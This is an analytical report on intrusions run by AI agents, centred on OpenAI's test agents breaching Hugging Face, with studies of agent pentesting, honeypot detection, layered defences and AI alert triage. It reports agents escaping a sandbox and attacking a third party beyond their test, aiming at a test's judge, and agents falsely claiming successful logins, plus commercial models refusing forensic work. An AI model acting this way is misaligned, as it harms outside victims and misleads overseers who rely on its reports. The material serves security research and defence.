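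AI also played a small part in break-ins overall, at least in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident-response unit, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations that year and still attributes most successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. National figures for 2026 are scarce. Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks that used AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure.

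Together, these sources suggest that intrusions directed by people but carried out by highly autonomous agents are a fast-growing minority of known AI-assisted attacks. The known cases are not a random sample, so they can't show what share of all intrusions are of this kind.

Some of the bias makes autonomy look more common than it is. Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were notable and new, and warns that they are not typical. Security companies also have a commercial interest in describing attackers as autonomous, because many sell automated defences. In its account of hackerbot-claw, StepSecurity repeatedly advertises a product that would have blocked the attack.

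Some autonomous attacks also stay hidden because each AI company sees only the misuse of its own models. Anthropic's detailed reports therefore cover Claude much more fully than its competitors. The company's September report found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, but Anthropic cannot see what attackers do with comparable models from other companies.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns models that attackers run themselves. ITPro reports that a group linked to China, which Google calls UNC6508, hosted a model on hacked cloud machines during a campaign against US medical facilities. AI companies don't receive the prompts in such cases, so they cannot ban the attackers or count the attacks. Investigators learn about the model only if they find the machine it ran on.

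## How does an intrusion run by agents differ from one led by people?

Agents break into systems through the same stages as people. Most of the known differences are of degree, meaning that a larger or better-funded human team could do the same thing. The clearest differences of kind, where no human team could or would do the same, are in the agents' aims and in how they respond to deterrence.

### Speed

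Dubach adds up Hugging Face's daily totals and gets 17,613 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, a period of just under 108 hours. The agents therefore averaged about 163 actions an hour, nights included. noze lists 1,135 actions on 10 July, or 47 an hour, when the agents were mostly doing reconnaissance. It lists 7,677 on 11 July, when they got in, which averages about 320 an hour, or one every 11 seconds, over the whole day.

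These rates are for groups of agents. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and on the busiest day they averaged 11 recovered actions each, which a person could type in a few minutes. Each agent did more than that, because Hugging Face could not recover everything, but the hourly rate still depends more on the number of agents than on how fast each one worked. The several operations per second in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign also came from many copies of Claude working at once.

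Ordinary hacking tools are much faster than agents. A network scanner can check thousands of addresses a second, but it repeats the same check each time. An agent can choose each action based on the last result, which used to require a person.

Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) argues that human-led campaigns pause between stages, which gives defenders time, while agents run the stages as one continuous loop. The July attack partly fits this description. The agents took eleven and a half hours to get from reading files on a Hugging Face machine to running commands on it, but hundreds of them kept trying throughout a Saturday.

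The difference in speed between agents and people is one of degree, and nobody knows how much faster agents are. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that there is no comparable human baseline and no common measure of the pace of attack and defence.

### Why agents can afford to fail

Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the agents' actions failed. The blogger dyb writes in *Attacker Work Effort Finally Has a Unit* that the agents got in by making a large number of attempts rather than by finding a clever method.

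A failed attempt takes an agent a few seconds and a little computation, and the agent can use the error message in its next attempt. If the agent runs out of time, another can continue from its notes.

When people run an intrusion, each failed action takes up skilled workers' time. If each action took a person five minutes, 17,613 actions would take almost 1,470 hours, or about 37 working weeks, and most of that time would go on failures. Criminals also take a personal risk with every attempt, because it could alert the victim or leave evidence for the police.

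Human attackers choose a few promising routes and drop the rest. A weakness that is awkward to exploit can survive for years because no attacker thinks it is worth an afternoon's work. Agents can try it anyway, and Hugging Face, quoted by Forlini, describes "a step increase in the number of paths an attacker can test".

An attack run by agents can still be expensive, even if each failed attempt costs little. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and many of their transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A criminal would have to pay for that much computation or steal access to it. A large enough human organisation could also test thousands of paths, so the difference between agents and people is one of degree, but few organisations could have afforded the staff.

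### Agents and professionals on the same network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared how ten security professionals and several AI agents searched for flaws in a large research university's computer science networks. The networks had about 8,000 machines and real users. Each professional received $2,000, an account with student-level access, and up to ten hours to work.

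The researchers tested six existing agents and one of their own, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model starts other agents to follow up leads, and a separate module checks their findings. One version ran on GPT-5 alone and the other on a mix of models. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted. Each valid finding earned points for its technical difficulty and the harm it could cause.

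| Participant | Valid findings, out of those submitted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 of 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

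The other three agents found nothing. Two refused the task and one got stuck in reconnaissance. GPT-5's three scores in the table differ widely, so the harness mattered a great deal.

The agents made more errors than the professionals. About 97% of the professionals' submissions were valid, compared with 68% of those from the two versions of ARTEMIS combined. In one case ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords, but the site had only sent it back to the login page. Claude made similar false claims in GTG-1002. The difference is one of degree, and attackers can reduce it by having agents retest their findings.

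The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour and the mixed version $59, compared with $60 for a professional. At those rates, ten hours of work comes to about $30 per valid finding for the GPT-5 version, $66 for the mixed version and $87 for the average professional. The mixed version, which was the better of the two, was only a little cheaper than a person. These figures leave out the wages of the researchers, who watched the agents the whole time.

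ARTEMIS and the professionals had different strengths. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control a Windows machine through a graphical web page. ARTEMIS, which worked through text commands, missed it. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its page. It could also run up to eight agents at once to pursue separate leads, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it.

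Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found but it had missed. With enough hints, it found all four, which suggests that it had more trouble noticing the flaws than exploiting them.

Both the agents and the professionals probably did better in the study than they would in a real attack, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed some actions they would normally have blocked. Ten professionals are also too few for a reliable ranking, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

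### Newer models in simulated company networks

By 2026, agents could carry out longer attacks on their own. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones, in which a full attack takes 32 steps. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the attack on a second network, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

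*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 in 60-minute sessions on eight simulated networks. The agent captured 67 of 164 flags (41%). It captured every flag in four small and medium networks, but only 20 of 30 in a larger, 30-machine company network.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that leading models could complete a meaningful share of realistic attacks. The models exploited real flaws in web software, moved through internal networks and discovered flaws that were not part of the benchmark.

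These results are weak evidence of how agents would perform against well-defended companies. AISI's agents started with access to a network that had no active defenders or security software, and they faced no penalty for setting off an alert. Claude Opus 4.6's 67 flags also came from networks without any defence. AISI's 20 hours is an estimate, so its tests do not show how professionals would have done under the same conditions.

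### Skill

The July attack required knowledge of dataset formats, cloud accounts, Kubernetes, private networks and automated build systems. A human team would usually need several specialists for this. One model has some knowledge of all these subjects, and so does every agent that runs on it.

Agents also reduce the skill a person needs to launch an attack. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial for AISI in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that in its research with human participants, most novices and even technically trained people failed the harder challenges, despite having eight hours and help from chatbots running on models from August 2025. People without hacking expertise can now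 solve all these challenges with agents.

Agents make only a difference of degree for a government with a large hacking unit. They matter more to a lone attacker with little training, who could not have attempted such intrusions before. But RAND's challenges included no defenders, and defenders may also be getting better with AI.

### Persistence and coordination

OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. In the university study, however, Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after less than two hours, while the professionals kept submitting findings throughout their time. The July agents were persistent partly because OpenAI had trained them to be, but they stopped when their runs ended, whereas human spies have stayed inside networks for months. Agents can work without rest, but a human team can do the same in shifts.

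OpenAI also argues that defenders should stop counting on human limits on attention and coordination to hold attackers back. In July, an agent could post a discovery to the message board and hundreds of others could start using it without any training. But the group also wasted work, as human organisations do. METR quotes PHASEONE[big], the main organiser, complaining of "too many duplicate efforts".

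The agents' willingness to fail for one another's benefit is more unusual. According to METR, the group achieved results that even a very long-running agent would probably not have achieved alone. Many of these results depended on the experiments in which agents put their own attempts at risk. Criminals seldom accept a certain loss to help strangers. This comes close to a difference in kind between agents and human intruders, though it may depend on how OpenAI trained these particular models.

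### Noise

The agents made a lot of noise, meaning activity that defenders can notice. At OpenAI, they set off alerts and overloaded the package store. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* contrasts "stealthy human actors" with "rapid, noisy AI agents".

Stealth is another difference of degree between agents and human attackers. The July agents had little reason to hide their activity, because they took account of the test's automated judge but not of security staff. A spy who directs agents could tell them to work slowly to avoid notice, and human attackers can attract attention too.

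An intrusion run by agents can be noisy and still go unnoticed. According to SANS, a security training organisation, agents can make many low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for an alert. noze reports that several security systems at Hugging Face picked up signs of the attack, but that nobody connected the signs in time.

### Aims and deterrence

The agents used their administrator rights at Hugging Face to look for information about a test, whereas a criminal with the same rights could have demanded a ransom or sold the access. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee whom Forlini quotes, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it issued a cloud command that could have destroyed something, it used a setting that only simulates the result. This may have been caution, but the setting is also a convenient way to check what a stolen credential allows.

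This difference is one of kind, but it applies only when no person directs the agents. When people do direct them, the agents' aims largely come from those people, as when a ransomware gang uses agents to get money.

Deterrence also works on the people who direct agents, but not on the agents themselves. Shutting down individual agents would not have been much of a threat in July either, since some of them were willing to end their own runs for the group. The agents responded to the risk of failing the test, but not to incentives that the law can offer.

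When no person directed an intrusion, the company that ran the agents is the one left to hold responsible. Schneier asks why US prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the attack to the Morris worm, a program that also began as an experiment and escaped, spreading across the early internet in 1988. One of his readers replied that prosecutors proved intent in the Morris case, while OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness.

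Schneier suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. To deter cyberattacks by threatening retaliation, a government needs to know whether anyone ordered them, but an intrusion that no one directed can look deliberate for days.

### Telling an agent from a person

Researchers can rarely tell for certain from a victim's ordinary logs whether an agent was involved, so some use honeypots, decoy systems for attracting and studying attackers. In late 2024, Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, built a honeypot containing prompt injections. A person would ignore these planted instructions, but an agent might follow them and reveal itself.

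Planting instructions for agents to follow is becoming less reliable because developers train models to resist them. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) instead built decoys that require an attacker to reveal information about itself. One decoy offers credentials but first requires a written explanation of a software change. Models differ in wording and in the details they include, so the explanation helps identify which model wrote it. The decoys can also include a direct question about the model's name, which many agents answer.

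The researchers tested 15 models and identified the right one about 90% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. They also identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. Harnesses differ, for example, in how long they let a command run, which a decoy can measure by responding slowly. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the stated names no longer helped to identify the models, but the agents' writing still did.

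Pasquini and colleagues assume that the attacker is an agent, so their accuracy figures do not measure how often the method would mistake a person for an agent. The method also chooses among known models, which is easier than identifying a new or modified one. The same caution applies to an earlier method they describe, which used the commands typed on a honeypot to identify the right family of models in 98% of sessions. Its developers tested seven models in a single scenario.

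Agents can also learn to avoid decoys, known as honeypots. Pasquini and colleagues cite a hacking agent that identified honeypots in 19% of cases by default and in 97% after it received a list of clues. Decoys can work well against agents without such help. *Honeyval* (2026) found that decoy web servers run by language models fooled most of the hacking agents it tested and kept them busy longer than simpler decoys did.

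On a real system without decoys, defenders must rely on weaker signs. An agent may work through the night, test many unrelated routes at once, and correct its commands within seconds of an error. SANS adds that agents sometimes leave monologues in the evidence. Written reasoning about the next step is strong evidence of a language model. Speed and long hours are weaker evidence than this, because scripts are also fast and human teams can work in shifts.

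### Ordinary moves or a dramatic shift?

Many security specialists think the attack on Hugging Face was less new than it looked. In *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an analyst at the SANS Internet Storm Center argues that "the techniques were mundane" and that any defender would recognise the combination of exposed credentials and software flaws. The analyst accepts that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, and that an unsupervised agent joining all the steps together was new.

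Kaspersky agrees that the agent did not invent anything, though it thinks the speed and scale change the economics of attacks. According to TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, Hugging Face itself judged that a capable human could have found the same weaknesses. The security company Elastic matched each stage of the attack to behaviour that its detection rules already look for. However, Elastic sells those rules, and matching them to a known attack is easier than catching an attack as it happens.

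The handler's article appeared before most of the evidence, and parts of it are now out of date. The handler recommended treating OpenAI's account as marketing until someone independent confirmed it, and METR has since confirmed much of the agents' behaviour. The handler also noted that the strongest models solved only 10 to 20% of the tasks in hacking benchmarks. OpenAI has since reported at least one correct answer for most of ExploitGym's tasks, though across many attempts.

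The first half of the attack was also harder than "mundane" suggests. Between 26 June and 13 July, the agents found and used at least three previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. People find such flaws too, but most criminals lack the skill to do so. Willison called the attack "very sophisticated" after reading Hugging Face's timeline.

OpenAI takes the opposite position to the handler, at least in its language. It calls groups of attacking agents "a dramatic shift in offensive attacker capability" and says they will require urgent improvements in security. But in the same report, OpenAI concedes that they "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that basic measures such as limiting each account's rights matter as much as ever. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in its claim, since it sells AI and recommends using more of it for defence.

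The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about how much speed and scale matter, which depends on the victim. A bank that already expects skilled, well-funded attackers will face more of them, and faster ones. The change is much larger for a small company whose main protection was that no skilled attacker would spend a week on it.

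## Does defence against AI attackers require AI?

Hugging Face and OpenAI both concluded from the July attack that defenders need AI of their own. The argument has three premises: agents act faster than people can respond, they produce more evidence than people can read, and they let attackers try every weakness with little effort. Many security specialists accept most of this but think ordinary measures matter more.

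### The argument from speed, volume and cost

Hugging Face used all three premises in its first disclosure. It wrote that agents make a broad, patient campaign cheaper and run it "at machine speed", so defending a platform now means "using AI on defense to keep pace".

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cites speed as a reason for Cyber Shield, a planned national system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. The agency believes attackers with AI can already cut reconnaissance and the search for flaws from weeks to minutes, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. In *AI is Already Powering Cyber-Attacks. Can it Power Cyber Defense?*, Nichols (2026) argues that defenders cannot respond effectively if they depend entirely on human-paced reviews. Nichols runs the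 security business at Elastic, which sells detection software.

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, and says that language models did in hours what would usually take days. SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, a summary of a panel discussion, calls log analysis on this scale "beyond any human team". But one of the panellists, Rob T. Lee, said that Hugging Face rebuilt its timelines in about a day with AI, and that this work used to take three or four. People could therefore have analysed the evidence without AI, but not in time to limit an attack that spread across several clusters in under 13 hours.

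The third premise is that agents can try many more ways into a system than human hackers can. Kaspersky estimates that an agent can try five hundred where a human might try five, so weaknesses that security teams had put aside as impractical to exploit become real threats. OpenAI warns that agents may find a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect system.

These premises show that defences must be fast and thorough, but not that they must use AI. A rule that denies a program access to a server takes effect instantly, however fast the attacker is. An attacker's speed is a reason to use AI only where someone has to make a judgement during the attack. Volume matters much more for detecting and investigating an attack than for preventing one. Cheap attempts are a reason to fix more weaknesses, but a security team already knows about the ones it put aside and needs time and money to fix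 them.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, objects that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers do. His NCSC blog post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, begins with a security researcher's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his point that an attacking agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works. Defensive work often has no such signal. It also takes place on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

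Chismon's objection is strongest for actions that change a running system, and weaker for reading logs or attacking a test copy, where a mistake doesn't interrupt anyone. He recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports, while improving security "the traditional way".

### What ordinary controls would have done at Hugging Face

Traditional defences include least privilege (giving each account only the rights it needs), isolation, short-lived credentials and separate layers of control. OpenAI still considers these measures vital, and the SANS panel recommended fixing basic weaknesses first.

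Isolating the machine that opened strangers' datasets would have helped most. According to Kaspersky, it had no sandbox or adequate isolation. If it had run in a sandbox with no credentials and no route to other services, the agents could still have used the same flaw to run commands there, but they would have found nothing to steal. They might still have escaped the sandbox, as they did at OpenAI, but they would have needed another flaw.

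Least privilege would have limited the damage after that. If the shared access tool had been limited to one cluster, stealing its credential would not have let the agents into the rest. Kaspersky also reports that a single stored object held 136 keys, so anyone who could read it got all of them.

Short-lived credentials would have helped more late in the attack than early on. If the first stolen credentials had expired after an hour, the agents could have repeated the file-reading trick to get new ones. But if the credentials collected on 11 July had expired within a day, the remaining agents would have had to steal new ones before they could copy the source code on 13 July. Expiry would not have stopped agents from forging credentials with the stolen signing key.

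Hugging Face could also have used single-use keys to add devices to its private network. Kaspersky writes that one key registered 181 devices without setting off an alert. But noze gives 181 as the number of devices the agents could reach, which fits OpenAI's account better.

Some standard advice would have made little difference. Kaspersky, for example, recommends blocking servers from contacting public services that attackers often use to send instructions. Here the instructions came from a public dataset on Hugging Face itself, and the workers presumably had to reach Hugging Face to do their job.

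Hugging Face also missed warnings from its ordinary defences. For several days these defences blocked attempts to trick its servers into sending requests, but according to Kaspersky nobody followed up. Most of Hugging Face's repairs did not need AI either. It fixed the dataset flaws, replaced credentials, tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters, and arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

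The right control is easy to pick after an attack. Despite its technical expertise, Hugging Face left one account with far too many rights. OpenAI's best argument for defensive AI is that such mistakes keep appearing, because production systems change quickly and several changes that look harmless can combine to create a security gap. OpenAI recommends that organisations have their own agents continuously try to break the rules that matter most. AI used this way helps keep ordinary controls working rather than replacing them.

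### How layers hold up against many attempts

Defenders worry about attempts that are easy to repeat because even layered controls let some through. Suppose an attack has to pass three layers of control, and each layer lets through one attempt in ten. If the layers fail independently, an attempt passes all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the layers stop 99.9% of attempts.

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, a person who makes 20 attempts has about a 2% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance, because the probability that all of them fail is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.

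| Change to the example | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| None: three independent layers and 1,000 attempts | 63% |
| One layer lets through one attempt in 100 | 9.5% |
| Every layer lets through one attempt in five | Over 99.9% |
| Any attempt that passes the second layer also passes the third | Over 99.9% |
| Defenders shut the attacker out after 100 attempts | 9.5% |
| Each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the attacker shut out, with no limit on attempts | 9.1% |

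Making one layer ten times stronger has the same effect as adding a fourth layer that lets through one attempt in ten. The attacker can cancel out either improvement by making 10,000 attempts. More capable agents also weaken every layer at once, as the third row shows. METR investigator Ajeya Cotra makes a similar point about test environments in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, where she calls relying only on better containment a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable in six months. An AI company can also train its own agents not to try to break out, which a platform can't do with the agents that attack it.

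Layers of defence often fail together. If the second and third layers accept the same stolen credential, one attempt in 100 gets through, and an attacker needs only 100 attempts for a 63% chance of success. OpenAI now plans two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk tests, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster, so that a single failure does not open both.

Attempts can also be correlated, which helps the defender. If the 1,000 attempts consist of 100 methods, each repeated ten times with the same result, the chance of success falls to 9.5%. Joshua Wright, another SANS panellist, noticed that the July agents kept repeating the same actions. The number of recorded actions therefore overstates how many different things they tried.

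The example is also too favourable to the defender because it assumes that every attempt starts from the beginning. OpenAI writes that attackers who face independent controls must get past all of them "simultaneously". Its own agents did not have to, because once one had posted a working credential on the message board, others could start from there.

If attackers keep their progress after a failed attempt, they need an average of ten attempts per layer, or 30 in total instead of 1,000. With 60 attempts, they have a 95% chance of passing all three layers. Defenders can send attackers back to the first layer by cancelling credentials and rebuilding machines.

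Detection can limit the attacker's chances even when attempts are free. If each failure carries a 1% chance of being locked out, an attacker who starts over after each failure has a 9.1% chance of success (0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01)), however long the attack goes on. An attacker who keeps the progress from each success still has a 77% chance. To reduce that to 15%, defenders would have to raise the chance of a lockout to 10% per failure and stop the attacker from returning through another account.

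Defenders can improve these odds without AI by planting fake credentials. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use one, so any attempt to do so suggests an intruder. SANS recommends using such decoys freely. An AI tool that notices attacks sooner would have the same effect in the calculation, so the case for buying one depends on how its performance and cost compare with those of the alternatives.

### Does more investment favour attackers or defenders?

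Layered defences may weaken as attackers improve, but defenders can improve too. Researchers call the relative advantage between the two sides the offence-defence balance. In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied how this balance changes as both sides invest more. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, summarise Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that, in hacking, extra investment tends to help attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high.

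An attacker can use any flaw that the defender has missed, so the defender has to look for all of them. But a system that does not change has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who invests enough could find them all.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find the same share of them. If each finds 10%, the attacker finds ten flaws, but the defender has fixed one of those on average, which leaves nine usable. If each finds 50%, 25 are usable. At 90% the number falls to nine, and at 100% it is zero. AI that helps both sides find flaws could therefore help attackers first and defenders later.

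The later advantage depends on the number of flaws staying roughly the same. Murphy and Stone point out that real systems keep changing and that even security fixes can introduce new flaws. According to them, Lohn expects in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that AI will increase the amount and complexity of software to defend, though it may also help people design safer systems. If the program in the example grew to have 300 flaws and both sides found 90% of them, the attacker would still have 27 usable ones, more than at any earlier point.

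The theory also fits software flaws better than the mistakes that let the July agents move through Hugging Face. A company can search for accounts with excessive rights too, but its staff create new ones during ordinary work. The defender in the example repairs every flaw it finds, but many companies leave known flaws open for months.

Other technologies may not follow the same pattern. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies, and that missiles probably favour the attacker. It adds that the balance between attack and defence matters most once AI systems approach the best possible performance in a field. Until then, defenders may be able to rely on having better models than their attackers, but afterwards they would have little or no such lead.

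Lohn doubts that it is useful to ask whether the balance favours attackers or defenders. "Balance" can refer to the incentive to attack, the damage attacks cause or the effort they take, and these need not change together. Whatever the answer, the aim is still to shift the balance towards defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that defensive AI can also shift it towards attackers, who may use the same tools to find flaws. It treats the net effect as an open question.

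### The short run and the long run

Some of the disagreement about defensive AI is about timing. The NCSC says in an assessment that keeping pace with the most advanced AI will almost certainly be critical to security over the next decade. Chismon, also at the NCSC, says that organisations cannot wait for agents to protect them. Both can be right, because defensive agents may become necessary before they are reliable enough to act alone. In September Martin reported that the NCSC would soon publish a research agenda on this problem as part of Cyber Shield.

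Recent evidence suggests that the period of greater danger has begun. In September, Martin reported that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, however, the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking frameworks and cheap models. It found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker.

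The best models are still improving. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that AISI has built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the designers had planted no flaw in the test network. The NCSC's main advice was still to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. Automatic updates can install fixes that quickly for standard software without AI. A company that writes its own software also has to write the fixes, and few companies have enough programmers to do that in hours.

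New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to assume that attackers will get in. It recommends minimum security standards, layered controls and monitoring for suspicious behaviour, with AI supplementing the skills of staff.

### Large platforms and small companies

How much a defender gains from AI also depends on the resources it already has. Murphy and Stone distinguish "leading-edge" organisations, which can invest quickly when threats change, from "trailing-edge" ones, which rely on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install fixes. They argue that Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory barely applies to trailing-edge organisations, because it assumes that defenders respond when attackers invest more.

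Many companies have not taken basic security steps. The NCSC advises installing security updates within hours, but in a 2025 UK government survey cited by Murphy and Stone, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing them within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

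Murphy and Stone think this neglect may once have been a reasonable risk. There were many more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers, so most were not worth attacking. If breaking into Larkfield Albums, the invented photo-book company, would earn a criminal $1,000 but take a skilled person a week, few would bother. If an agent could do it for $100, Larkfield would be worth attacking, and so would thousands of companies like it.

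Larkfield would gain more from automatic updates and two-factor authentication than from an AI system whose warnings nobody had time to read. It could also get some protection without running AI itself. Murphy and Stone note that companies using Google's infrastructure benefit from Google's spending on security, though they remain responsible for their own software and settings.

A large hosted platform has a stronger case for defending with AI. It has to open files from strangers, it attracts many more attempted break-ins, and its systems change too often for occasional human checks to keep up. It also has engineers who can act on what an AI tool finds. But it still needs the ordinary controls, because a defensive agent that spots an intruder in minutes may be too late if the first stolen credential gives access to every cluster.

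Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks on trailing-edge organisations much more frequent, but to give defenders only limited help. Companies generally increase security spending after an attack, so many may not improve their defences until they have suffered serious damage.

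## How well does AI detect and reconstruct an intrusion?

Security teams use AI to notice an attack while it is happening and to work out afterwards what the attacker did. Hugging Face used it for both in July. AI helped reveal the attacking agents, but the company shut them out only on the third day after they got in. AI then reconstructed the attack much faster than people could have. But METR found serious mistakes when it gave AI similar work, and language models did badly in two recent tests of reading security logs.

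### From raw logs to a responder's phone

Computers record much of what happens on them. At Larkfield Albums, the invented photo-book company, the web server logs every request, the operating system logs the programs that start and the files they open, and the network equipment logs connections. A central system collects these records, and detection rules search them for unusual activity. If the program that shrinks customers' pictures starts a command line, which it has never done before, a rule raises an alert.

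Alert triage means sorting alerts to decide which need a responder's attention. When a language model does this, ordinary software gives it the alert and some background, such as what the machine is for. The model can then request log searches to find out which picture arrived just before the alert, what the command line did, and which credentials it read. Finally, the model rates the alert's severity and writes a short explanation. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a similar workflow, in which several coordinated models query common security logs and add context to an alert, though they do not work fully on their own.

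An analyst often needs more than one log to tell whether an attack worked. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web server that receives a suspicious request and returns a normal status code. The web log shows the attempt but not whether it succeeded. To find out, the analyst also needs the operating system's record of any command that ran and the network's record of any data that left.

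Triage also has to connect alerts with one another. Suppose three kinds of odd event each occur innocently on one in 100 of a company's machines on any given day. None is worth escalating on its own. If the events are unrelated, all three will occur innocently on only about one machine in a million on any given day (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), so the combination is a strong sign of an attack. In practice, innocent events often share a cause. A software update, for example, can trigger all three at once, and the model has to recognise this.

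The last step is usually a simple rule. If the severity is above a set level, the system pages whoever is on call, at any hour. Otherwise, the alert waits in a queue until someone reads it.

This level is hard to set well because real attacks are so rare. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study of a working security centre in which only 0.01% of network alerts came from true attacks. At that rate, ten of every 100,000 alerts are real. The table shows what happens at different false-alarm rates if a triage model correctly passes on nine of the ten.

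| Share of harmless alerts that the model wrongly passes on | False pages | Share of pages that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | About 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | About 10 | 47% |

If a model correctly dismissed 99% of harmless alerts, more than 99 of every 100 pages it sent would therefore still be false alarms. Staff soon learn to ignore such a system, or they raise its paging threshold, and a real attack may then stay in the queue.

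### Why the alarm came late

Hugging Face uses a language model to triage its alerts, and says that linking several alerts revealed the attack. The company's engineers, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, had to connect "thousands of low-signal events" from several systems while the agents kept trying new routes. The many failed attempts made the few successful ones harder to see.

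According to the daily totals noze lists, the agents had carried out 94% of the recovered actions by the end of Sunday 12 July, the day before the company cut off their access.

Two accounts of Hugging Face's timeline explain the delay differently. One, by noze, blames a failure to connect the warning signs in time. In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale, writing for the security company SecureLayer7, says that the AI did connect them, but that a bug kept the system from raising the alert's priority and paging the on-call staff.

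Hatagale's version fits better with Hugging Face's statement that linked signals flagged the compromise. It also fits the company's decision to speed up its paging after the attack. If this version is right, the language model did the difficult part, but the result was wasted because of an ordinary paging rule. In both accounts, the alert's priority was too low, so a better model alone might not have helped.

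The Hugging Face case is weak evidence of how well AI triage works. In its disclosure, the company does not say when the first useful alert appeared, how many alerts the system handles in a normal week, or how many of them are false. There is also no way to know how long the same staff would have taken without the AI.

### Rebuilding the attack

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face matched its own records with logs it recovered from the agents' outside machine while shutting them out. It grouped the more than 17,000 actions it found into about 6,280 clusters, according to the summary Schneier quoted.

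Hugging Face ran AI agents over the whole collection. The agents put the actions in order, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, extracted signs of the attack that defenders could search for elsewhere, and separated real damage from activity that had no effect. The company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines because commercial models had refused much of the work.

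The decoding was probably the most useful part. Much of the agents' data was encoded, and an ordinary text search found only about a quarter of the exposed secrets, according to noze. GLM-5.2 helped work out the encoding, which let the company find four times as many. A defender has to cancel every stolen credential to keep an intruder out, so a list missing three-quarters of them would have been dangerous.

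Hugging Face says AI cut the analysis from days to hours. That is plausible, but nobody repeated the work by hand to check, and the SANS panel's figures suggest a smaller time saving.

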